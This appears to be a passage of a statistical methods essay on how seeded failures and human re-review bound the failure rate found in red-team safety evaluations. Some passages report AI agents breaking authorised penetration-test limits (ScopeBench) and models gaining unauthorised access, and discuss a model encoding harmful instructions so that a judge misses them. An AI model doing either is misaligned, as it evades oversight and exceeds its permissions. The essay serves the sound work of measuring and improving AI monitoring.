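Many airports seed their screeners' work using threat image projection, a system that occasionally merges a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a passenger's bag. A screener who spots the threat learns immediately that it was fictional. The airport records the share of projected threats that each screener catches, which is a seed recall. As Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) explain in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, EU rules require screeners at many airports to retrain and pass a test if their recall falls below a minimum.

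At one European airport, screeners caught 88% of the projected threats. Riz à Porta and colleagues think this probably overstates how many real weapons they would catch. Some projected threats look artificial, and others appear where no terrorist would put them, such as a gun on top of a small purse. Fifty-one of the airport's screeners rated 600 images and judged about 34% unrealistic in at least one of these ways. The share was 65% for threats projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% for threats projected into bags.

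These unrealistic images can explain only part of any overstatement. Even if the screeners caught all of them, they must have caught about 82% of the others to reach 88% overall. But the ratings cover only flaws that screeners can consciously notice, and few screeners have seen a real bomb in an X-ray.

The scores are more reliable for comparing screeners, since those who catch more projected threats also do better on a certification test. A red team could use seeds to find its best reviewers even if the seeds are too easy to give an accurate recall estimate.

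### The low-prevalence effect

Prevalence is the share of items that contain a target. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner first measured its effect on visual search in 2005, using simulated luggage. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025), people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. Lowering prevalence therefore reduced recall from 0.93 to 0.70. Researchers have since found this low-prevalence effect in searches for letters, skin lesions and road hazards.

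Experienced radiologists also seem to miss more targets when targets are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) used a design much like the seeding protocol described earlier. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 normal ones into a hospital's routine screening work. This raised the share of cancers from about 0.3% to only 1%, and none of the 14 radiologists reported recognising a planted case. Each case went to one radiologist, and together they missed 15 of the 50 cancers, or 30%.

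Six of the radiologists later read all 100 cases, half of which had cancer, in a laboratory session. They missed 12% of the cancers on average. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one found each of the other eight.

The setting changed along with the prevalence, so prevalence may not explain the whole difference. Evans and colleagues argue that radiologists should, if anything, try harder when they believe the patients are real. The sample was also small, and the exact 95% interval for the clinic's miss rate is 18% to 45%.

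Airport security officers also did better with more targets. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes an experiment in which officers examined five sets of bags, and only the fourth contained many weapons. They were better at detecting weapons in that set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth, although practice could explain some of it.

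How often a type of target appears also affects whether people find it. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches in an airport-screening game. Players found 92% of the targets that appeared in more than 1% of searches but only 27% of those that appeared in less than 0.15%, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. So a red-team reviewer who often sees weapons instructions might still miss a kind of failure that rarely appears.

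### Reluctance to say "present" and stopping early

People can miss a rare target because they demand more evidence before reporting one, or because they stop looking sooner. Psychologists measure the first tendency with signal detection theory, which separates a person's ability to tell targets from other items (sensitivity, d′) from their reluctance to say "present" (the criterion, c):

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

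c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

H is recall, the share of targets that the person reports, and F is the false-alarm rate. The function z converts a proportion into the matching number of standard deviations on a normal curve. If c rises while d′ stays the same, the person misses more targets and raises fewer false alarms. "Sensitivity" here means d′, not recall as it does in medicine.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, a July 2026 meta-analysis by Caruso, Fox and colleagues, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each between a prevalence of 1–30% and one of 40–60%. At low prevalence, the criterion moved towards "absent" by 1.80 standard deviations (95% interval 1.46 to 2.14). Sensitivity differed by only 0.13 standard deviations, and the interval included zero. The criterion figure may be too high, because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts and data were unavailable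 for more than half of the eligible comparisons.

The radiologists' results are less clear-cut. In the clinic, their false-alarm rate was 20%, and the formulas give a criterion of 0.16 and a sensitivity of 1.37. In the laboratory, the false-alarm rate was 27%, the criterion −0.28 and the sensitivity 1.79. They therefore seem to have been both more reluctant to report cancer and worse at recognising it in the clinic. But the difference in false-alarm rates was not statistically significant, so the data cannot reliably separate the two explanations.

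Eye-tracking gives more direct evidence about stopping early. When targets are rare, people look at fewer objects before giving up, according to a review by Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues (2019), *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. They are also less likely to recognise a target after looking straight at it, so a longer search would not prevent every miss.

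Haste alone does not seem to explain the criterion shift. If people missed rare targets only because they were used to answering "absent" quickly, they should answer "present" quickly when nearly every bag contains a target. Schneier (2010), in *The Limits of Visual Inspection*, quotes a study in which 98% of simulated bags contained a target. False alarms increased, but the "present" answers did not get faster.

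A red team would need different remedies for the two problems. Reviewers who are reluctant to call borderline outputs failures could mark them "unsure" and pass them to a colleague. That won't help reviewers who stop reading before they reach the harmful passage. To check for this, the team could place the harmful passage early in some seeds and late in others, and compare recall.

### How seeds change the grading

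Adding seeds makes failures more common in the stream. Suppose 2,000 outputs contain two failures, a rate of 0.1%. Adding 60 seeds raises the rate to 3%.

The change is much larger for the people who confirm flags. If the judge flags both failures and 12 safe outputs, reviewers receive 14 flags, of which 14% are failures. If the judge also flags 54 of the 60 seeds, reviewers receive 68 flags, of which 82% are failures. After confirming dozens of failures, they may be more willing to confirm the next flag than they would be in a run without seeds.

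In the earlier example, reviewers confirmed 48 of those 54 seeds, which gave an upper bound of 0.27% on the failure rate. If reviewers' recall fell without seeds by the same proportion as the radiologists' did, from 0.88 to 0.70, the bound would rise to about 0.34%.

Outputs that reviewers grade alongside the seeds don't need this correction, provided the seeds resemble the real failures, because any extra alertness then applies to both. Seed recall is too high when the team measures it in a special session full of seeds, or measures it once and reuses it for later runs without seeds.

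One solution is to add seeds slowly, as Evans and colleagues did. But if seeds make up only 1% of the stream, 60 seeds require 6,000 items. At that rate, a re-review of 300 outputs would include about three seeds, so the team would have to combine results from many exercises. Another solution is to use the same proportion of seeds in every run, so that the measured recall always applies to the conditions in which people work. Airports similarly project threats continually. Donnelly and colleagues cite one field study in which projected threats appeared at a rate of 4%, well above the rate of real ones.

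The low-prevalence effect could reverse for people who review text. When people sort items one at a time without feedback, they may widen a category as examples of it become rarer. Reviewers who rarely see serious failures might likewise start flagging milder ones, and adding seeds would then lower their recall. Caruso and colleagues report that in image searches closer to real work, withholding feedback removed the shift towards "absent" but did not reliably produce the opposite shift. Red-team reviewers usually get little feedback, so laboratory studies that give feedback after every answer may overstate the low-prevalence effect for them.

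A red team could measure the effect by comparing reviewers' recall at two seed frequencies. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the radiologists', it would need about 80 seeds at each frequency. At a frequency of 1%, reviewers would have to read about 8,000 items.

### Added targets as a remedy

If people find more targets when targets are common, planting extra ones might improve their work as well as measure it. Chen and Howe (2016) tested this in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, using simulated images and mostly student participants. They compared two ways of spending the same reading time:

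- **Double screening:** two people read each image, and a third settles disagreements.
- **Catch trials:** one person reads each image, and the time saved goes to extra images that always contain a target, with feedback after each.

The catch trials raised prevalence from 4% to 44%, and participants knew about them. In the experiment with simulated tumours, the odds were about 9 to 1 that catch trials gave a higher hit rate than double screening. But false alarms nearly tripled, to about 20%, and the odds of higher sensitivity were only 0.85 to 1. In an earlier experiment with letters, the odds of higher sensitivity were about 3 to 1, which is weak evidence. Chen and Howe therefore advised against a clinical trial.

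The catch trials may not have caused all the extra false alarms, because under that protocol a second reviewer also looked at every suspected target the first had rejected, and either reviewer could confirm it. Double screening did not include this second review. A red team might accept more false alarms than a cancer service, which would have to recall patients.

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports a clearer benefit in four experiments with students. The students looked for a letter among similar shapes, and 10% of the ordinary displays contained a given target. The researchers scattered 50 extra displays with known targets, called probes, among the ordinary ones and usually gave feedback on them. The hit rate on ordinary displays rose from 68% to 76% in the third experiment and from 69% to 74% in the fourth, while false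 alarms stayed rare.

The benefit depended on which targets the probes contained. In the second experiment, 160 students looked for both a T and an O, and the researchers varied how many probes contained each letter. The table shows the change in hit rate on ordinary displays, in standard deviations.

| Share of probes containing the target | Change in hit rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | −0.16 (not significant) |
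| 20% | 0.25 |
| 50% | 0.70 |
| 80% | 0.60 |
| 100% | 0.82 |

Eye-tracking suggests why: with probes, students inspected about as many shapes as before, but looked first at those resembling the more common probe target. Real objects vary more than these letters, so the benefit might extend to a wider range of targets in practice. Chen and Howe describe an earlier experiment in which frequent tools helped people find a rare tool, but frequent water bottles did not help them find a rare gun.

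Seeds can therefore overstate recall even in the run that contains them. If every seed is about weapons, reviewers may get better at spotting weapons instructions but no better at spotting fraud.

Feedback can help or hurt, depending on when people get it. Caruso and colleagues found that the criterion shift was almost one standard deviation larger when people got feedback after every trial (95% interval 0.08 to 1.86). When targets are rare, nearly all of that feedback confirms that no target was there. Becker and colleagues gave feedback only on probes, so students always learned that a target had been there. Even without feedback, probes helped students find the letter that appeared in most of the probes, but only students who got feedback also improved on the other letter.

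Kunar and colleagues gave untrained participants misleading feedback, telling them that they were missing about 40% of cancers and that most people missed 20%. The participants then missed fewer cancers than a group without feedback, by 1.63 standard deviations, but their false alarms rose by 1.29 standard deviations. Their sensitivity did not change significantly.

A team that wants to measure recall should hold back feedback until the run is over, because telling reviewers about a seed reveals that it was planted. In training, giving feedback only on seeds seems better.

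### Model judges and the frequency of failures

A model judge that grades each output in a separate call, with no memory of earlier calls, cannot learn from those calls how common failures are. Adding seeds does not change the judge's input for the other outputs, so seeding cannot make it more likely to flag failures among them. The judge's instructions could still create an expectation, for example by stating that most outputs are safe. *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* reports that expectations from instructions and from experience affect people's searches differently.

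A judge can see how many outputs are failures if it grades a batch in one call or receives its own earlier verdicts. Several obvious failures might make it more likely to flag a borderline one, or less likely because the borderline one looks mild by comparison. It might also stop after finding the first failure. People who search X-rays often miss a second target after finding one, and the judges of trading records similarly often left out one of two violations.

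Recall fell sharply in large batches of academic papers, as described earlier. Planted errors were equally common in small and large batches, so this result does not show whether the frequency of errors affects recall.

A red team can test whether its own judge's recall depends on the number of failures in a batch. To do this, it can place each of many seeds at the same position in two batches of ten, one with nine safe outputs and the other with five safe outputs and four other failures. Doing the same with safe look-alikes would show whether false alarms change too. If recall does change, the team can grade one output per call, or put at most one seed in each batch.

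## Combining seeding and re-review into one bound

Suppose a red team collects 10,000 outputs, each from a different prompt, and confirms no failures. The team also plants 200 seeds. The pipeline catches 96 of the 100 overt ones, such as plain lists of steps, and 60 of the 100 disguised ones, such as the same steps told as a story. People then read 500 outputs, chosen at random from those the judge passed, and find nothing harmful.

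These results support three different upper bounds on the failure rate, each at 95% confidence.

| Evidence | Outputs used | Lower limit on judge recall | Upper bound on failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seeds pooled (156 of 200) | 10,000 | 0.716 | 0.05% |
| Disguised seeds only (60 of 100) | 10,000 | 0.497 | 0.074% |
| Re-review alone | 500 | not needed | 0.60% |

The first two rows use the formula for a single recall figure and split the 5% error allowance equally between the zero count and recall. For 10,000 clean outputs, the numerator is 0.0369%, and dividing it by each recall limit gives the bounds. The re-review doesn't use the judge's recall, so the whole 5% goes to its own zero count.

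The re-review bound is about eight times as high as the bound from the disguised seeds, because people read only 500 outputs and the judge graded all 10,000. Even if the judge catches only half of the failures, its grading provides about as much evidence as 5,000 perfect readings. People would have to read about 4,000 outputs without finding a failure to match the 0.074% bound. Unlike the re-review bound, the seeded bounds hold only if the judge catches real failures at least as often as it catches seeds.

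### Why the lowest recall governs

As in the earlier example of overt and disguised failures, the judge's overall recall is a weighted average that depends on the mix of real failures, which a clean run doesn't reveal. The pooled seeds give the right answer if the two kinds are equally common, but only because the team happened to plant equal numbers of each. The average can't be lower than the smaller of the two recalls, though, so a bound that uses the smaller one holds for every mix:

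p ≤ (1 − α^(1/n)) / (lowest recall limit in any stratum)

Here α is the 2.5% allotted to the zero count. The other 2.5% doesn't have to be divided between the strata. Errors in the recall limits can make the bound too low only if the limit is too high for the stratum with the lowest true recall, which has at most a 2.5% chance of happening however many strata there are. A team that wants to let readers apply their own mix needs both limits to hold at once, so it should allot 1.25% to each stratum. This raises the worst-stratum bound slightly, to 0.076%.

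Knowing how many outputs belong to each stratum doesn't help much. Suppose 2,000 of the outputs came from attacks that ask for disguised answers. If all the failures were among those 2,000, the failure rate there could be as high as 0.37%, which would still be 0.074% of the whole run. Shen and colleagues estimate a failure rate and a recall for each stratum, then average the failure rates, weighted by stratum size. This cut their mean squared error by up to roughly 30% compared with the best alternative, but in a clean run the estimated failure rate is zero for every stratum.

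*Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests* (2020) takes a similar approach to early COVID-19 data, setting limits on the test's sensitivity instead of assuming one value. It uses these rather than limits on the share of test results that are correct, because researchers can set limits on sensitivity without assuming anything about how common the infection is.

About a third of the 0.074% bound comes from uncertainty about recall. If the team knew that the judge's recall on disguised failures was exactly 0.60, the bound would be 0.050%. Feng and colleagues call this kind of difference the "Oracle Gap". Adding disguised seeds would narrow it, but adding overt seeds would not affect the worst-stratum bound.

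A less conservative calculation would also narrow the gap. *Confidence Intervals for Prevalence Estimates from Complex Surveys with Imperfect Assays* (2022) uses melding, which turns the exact limits for each quantity into a distribution and combines the distributions. For the disguised seeds, melding gives about 0.05%. The split bound still seems the better main figure, because anyone can check that two error chances of 2.5% add up to at most 5%. Rougher approximations are riskier. In the simulations from *Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence* (2020), most 95% intervals worked properly when 10% of people had the disease, but when 0.4% had it, only an exact method and one other did.

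### One formula for both checks

If the team calculates both the seeded bound and the re-review bound and quotes the lower one, that bound could be wrong up to 10% of the time, because each has its own 5% chance of being wrong. The team should either choose its headline bound before seeing the results or combine the evidence.

To combine it, consider how a failure can come to light. The judge catches it with probability r. If the judge misses it, the output may still fall in the re-review sample, which has probability f, and the reviewer may recognise it, which has probability h. The chance that either check finds the failure is

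d = r + (1 − r) × f × h

The combined bound is then (1 − α^(1/n)) / d. In the worked audit, f is 500/10,000, or 0.05. If reviewers recognise every failure they read, the recall limit of 0.497 gives d = 0.522 and a bound of 0.071%.

The re-review therefore lowers the bound only from 0.074% to 0.071%. If the seeds are representative, reading 500 outputs by hand adds almost nothing. But it keeps d at 0.05 or above even if the judge's recall is zero, so the combined bound can't exceed 0.74%. This limit is a little higher than the 0.60% from re-review alone because half of the error allowance is used for the recall estimate.

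Whether 0.07% is low enough depends on how bad a mistake would be. Kaur gives a rule for deciding this. If a regulator starts with even odds that a model is unsafe, and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, a clean result has to shift the odds by a factor of 100. A shift that large between failure rates of 0.1% and 0.05% takes 9,204 outputs with a perfect judge, and about 18,500 with a recall of 0.497. The 10,000 outputs in this audit would be enough with a perfect judge but are too few with this one.

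### A kind of failure that nobody seeded

Recall may be lower on some unseeded kind of failure than on any of the seeded strata. Suppose the model sometimes writes harmful instructions in a simple code. The judge misses all of these, and the team didn't think to seed any. The table shows how the bounds change with the share of failures that are coded, if the judge's recall on all the others is 0.497.

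| Share of failures that are coded | Judge's overall recall | Bound from judge alone | Bound with re-review added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 0.074% | 0.071% |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.15% | 0.13% |
| 90% | 0.05 | 0.74% | 0.38% |
| 99% | 0.005 | 7.4% | 0.67% |
| 100% | 0 | none | 0.74% |

A moderate share of coded failures weakens the seeded bound only somewhat. If half of the failures are coded, the bound doubles. The judge's grading becomes less informative than the 500 readings when about 88% of failures are coded. Safety training could produce a share that high by removing most of the failures that people know how to recognise and leaving the others.

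The last column assumes that reviewers can read the code. If they can't, h is zero for coded failures too, and neither check gives an upper bound on how many there are.

Once somebody thinks of coded failures, testing for them by seeding takes less work than re-review. If the team plants 100 coded seeds and the judge catches five, the lower limit on recall for that stratum is 0.016 and the worst-stratum bound becomes 2.2%. The team now knows much more about its judge, but its bound looks 30 times worse. A team evaluated on its headline figure therefore has a reason to leave out the hardest kinds of seed. Readers can catch this only if the report lists the kinds of failure that have no seeds.

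### When the two checks disagree

Suppose instead that the re-review had found some failures. If 0.074% of the passed outputs were failures, a random sample of 500 would contain at least one failure about 31% of the time, at least two about 5%, and at least three about 0.6%.

One failure would therefore be no reason to distrust the seeds. The team would replace the zero in the combined formula with the exact upper limit for one failure, and the bound would rise from 0.071% to 0.11%.

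If re-review found three failures in 500, we would estimate about 60 failures in the full log, and at least 14 at 97.5% confidence. If the judge caught none of them and its misses were independent, its recall on real failures would be below about 23%, again at 97.5% confidence. That would be far below the 60% of disguised seeds it caught, so the seeds were probably easier to catch than the real failures.

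The team should then stop using the seed recall, because the combined formula would still give a bound of 0.17%, well below the 0.6% failure rate in the random sample. Re-review alone gives an upper bound of about 1.5%. Before dropping the seeds, the team should check whether the three failures came from one attack template, which would make them closer to one observation than three, and whether the reviewers used the same criteria as the people who confirmed the seeds.

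A re-review that finds no missed failures is much weaker evidence in favour of the seeds. If coded failures made up 0.3% of outputs and the judge caught none of them, the log would contain about 30. People reading 500 outputs would still find none of them about 22% of the time.

In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. An automatic gate meant to fail bad conversations failed none of 100, but people who read the same conversations confirmed 23 distinct defects, such as mishandled order confirmations. By the rule of three, the gate's recall on such defects was below about 13%.

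Zhang and colleagues then looked at why the gate had reported no failures. In a larger set of 220 conversations, the judge had noted suspected bugs in 125, but the gate didn't use the judge's notes or scores. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. Planting a few defective conversations and following them to the final verdict would probably have revealed this within a day. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a failure rate of zero from such a gate can't bound the true rate without independent human data. Confirmed seeds are one form of such data, but a gate that catches none of them still gives no bound.

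Unmarked seeds can also check the re-review, which matters because reviewers miss defects. In Zhang and colleagues' data, two annotators independently read the same 80 conversations. One flagged 15 and the other nine, with eight in common. Seven of the eight disagreements were real defects that one annotator had missed, so the less thorough annotator found at most nine of about 15 defects, or 60%. If reviewers in the worked audit had an h of 0.6, the bound from re-review alone would be 1.0% instead of 0.60%.

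A team that runs many exercises can compare the two checks over time. Agarwal and colleagues show that a claimed recall of 95% is wrong for a set of records once the confirmed misses exceed about 5.3% of the violations caught. For a claimed recall of 50%, the threshold is one confirmed miss per violation caught. They also warn that this ratio can cause false alarms, because it divides misses by the number of violations caught, not the number that occurred. If violations become rarer or the criteria become narrower, the judge catches fewer violations and the ratio can rise, even though the judge hasn't changed.

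In veterinary testing, recall measured under controlled conditions can differ from recall in the field. According to *Lumpy skin disease epidemiological report IV*, a blood test for this cattle disease caught 83% of infections in experiments but 59% in a preliminary field study in Bulgaria. Later field trials in Serbia and North Macedonia resolved most of the disagreement by giving 75–80%, and the report used 80%. At that recall, officials would need to sample 106 herds to detect the disease with 95% confidence if 3.5% of herds had it, compared with 144 herds at 59%. A red team can get field results for its judge through re-review.

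### A floor that doesn't depend on the judge

*ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) separates what can be proved from what a judge estimates. It tested whether AI agents respect the limits set for a penetration test, an authorised attempt to break into a client's systems. Each of 30 tasks asked the agent to find a secret code that it could reach only by doing something the instructions prohibited. Submitting the code therefore proved that the agent had broken the rules, and a short script could check for it.

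Eight models made 1,440 attempts under these limits. The script confirmed violations in 227, or 16%. This is a lower bound, because an agent can break the rules without finding or submitting the code. A judge, Claude Sonnet 5, read the other 1,213 attempts and flagged 331, which raised the total to 39%.

An expert then read 50 of the flagged attempts and 50 of the passed ones without seeing the judge's verdicts. The expert confirmed 36 of the flags and found no violations among the passed attempts. With those results, the Rogan–Gladen correction lowers the overall violation rate from 39% to about 32%. Caldwell and colleagues report corrected rates for each model, but only as a sensitivity analysis, a check on how much the answer depends on the judge's errors. Their primary results are the proven floor and the uncorrected total.

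That order seems right because the floor holds even if the judge is useless, whereas the correction depends on one expert's labels and assumes the judge makes errors at the same rate for every model.

The judge's measured recall of 100% is also uncertain, because the expert read only 50 of the 882 attempts that the judge had passed. The expert found no violations in those 50, which is consistent with a violation rate of up to 5.8%, or about 51 missed violations among the 882. If 72% of the judge's 331 flags were correct, it caught about 238 violations, so its recall on these attempts could be as low as about 0.82.

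The tasks also produced 46 natural seeds, which were attempts where the agent found the code but never submitted it, so the script recorded no violation. The code still appeared in the agent's log, which proved that the agent had crossed the boundary. The judge flagged all 46. If they were independent, that would support a recall of at least 0.94 for this kind of violation, but they came from at most 30 tasks. The result is also weak evidence about recall on violations in which the agent never reached the code.

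A red team with a clean result has a floor of zero, so it can't use the script in quite the same way, but it can borrow the design. It can build some tasks so that a harmful action leaves a trace a program can detect. Any such trace in an output the judge passed is then a confirmed miss.

### What developers publish

In a published search of about 481 million transcripts, Anthropic used known cases as a check. It had already found four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security evaluations. The search found those four again and no others as severe. Finding all four supports a lower bound on recall of only about 0.47 at 95% confidence, even if the four were independent and typical. Anthropic also knew about the four incidents when it broadened the search.

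The fourth incident shows why a report should state what the search covered. An earlier scan of about 141,000 transcripts missed it because the scan left out a set of transcripts from models that turned out to have internet access. Even perfect recall on the scanned transcripts wouldn't have found the incident. Anthropic found it only when it later scanned the omitted set.

GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* concludes that Anthropic and OpenAI publish too little for outsiders to assess how well their monitoring works end to end. It recommends that companies report the share of outputs they monitor, the share of planted cases that reach human review, and the share of those that reviewers escalate.

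Kaur's template for reporting a clean red-team result has 22 fields, including the exact number of outputs, the number of samples per prompt and the clustering between outputs, but none for the judge's recall. A reader could use the completed template to calculate the bound for a perfect judge, but would need the seed counts to adjust it for a real one.

Reports also need to give the confidence level. *SignalCount* (2026) describes a service that estimates how many records in a large collection match a description. If a sample of n records contains no matches, the service reports an upper limit of 2.303/n rather than zero. This allows a 10% chance of error, and the service never reports a limit below 1%. Without that minimum, 500 readings with no matches would give a limit of 0.46%, compared with 0.60% if a 5% chance of error were allowed. Both figures are correct, but readers can't compare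 them without knowing the confidence levels.

### What a report of a clean result should state

To let a reader recompute the bound, a report should give:

- the written criteria for a failure, and the prompts, attacks and harm categories in the run
- the number of outputs, the number of different prompts, and the number of samples per prompt
- the number of outputs that never reached the judge or came back without a grade
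- the exact judge, its instructions, its cutoff, and the rule for combining repeated readings
- the number of outputs the judge flagged, and the number that reviewers confirmed
- for each stratum, the number of seeds planted, flagged by the judge and confirmed by reviewers
- the source of the seeds, and whether anyone had used them to choose or adjust the judge
- the kinds of failure that the criteria cover but the seeds don't
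- for the re-review, how people chose the sample, how many outputs they read, how many failures they found, and how many unmarked seeds they caught
- the confidence level and the split of the error allowance, and whether the team fixed both before seeing the results

The number of prompts can affect the bound as much as the seeds do. If the 10,000 outputs were 25 samples from each of 400 prompts, the clustering adjustment described earlier would raise the worst-stratum bound from 0.074% to about 0.25%.

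Readers can also use these figures to recalculate the bound under their own assumptions. Someone who thinks the disguised seeds were too easy might assume the judge would have caught only 30 of 100 harder ones. The lower limit on recall would then be 0.21, and the bound on the failure rate would be 0.17%.
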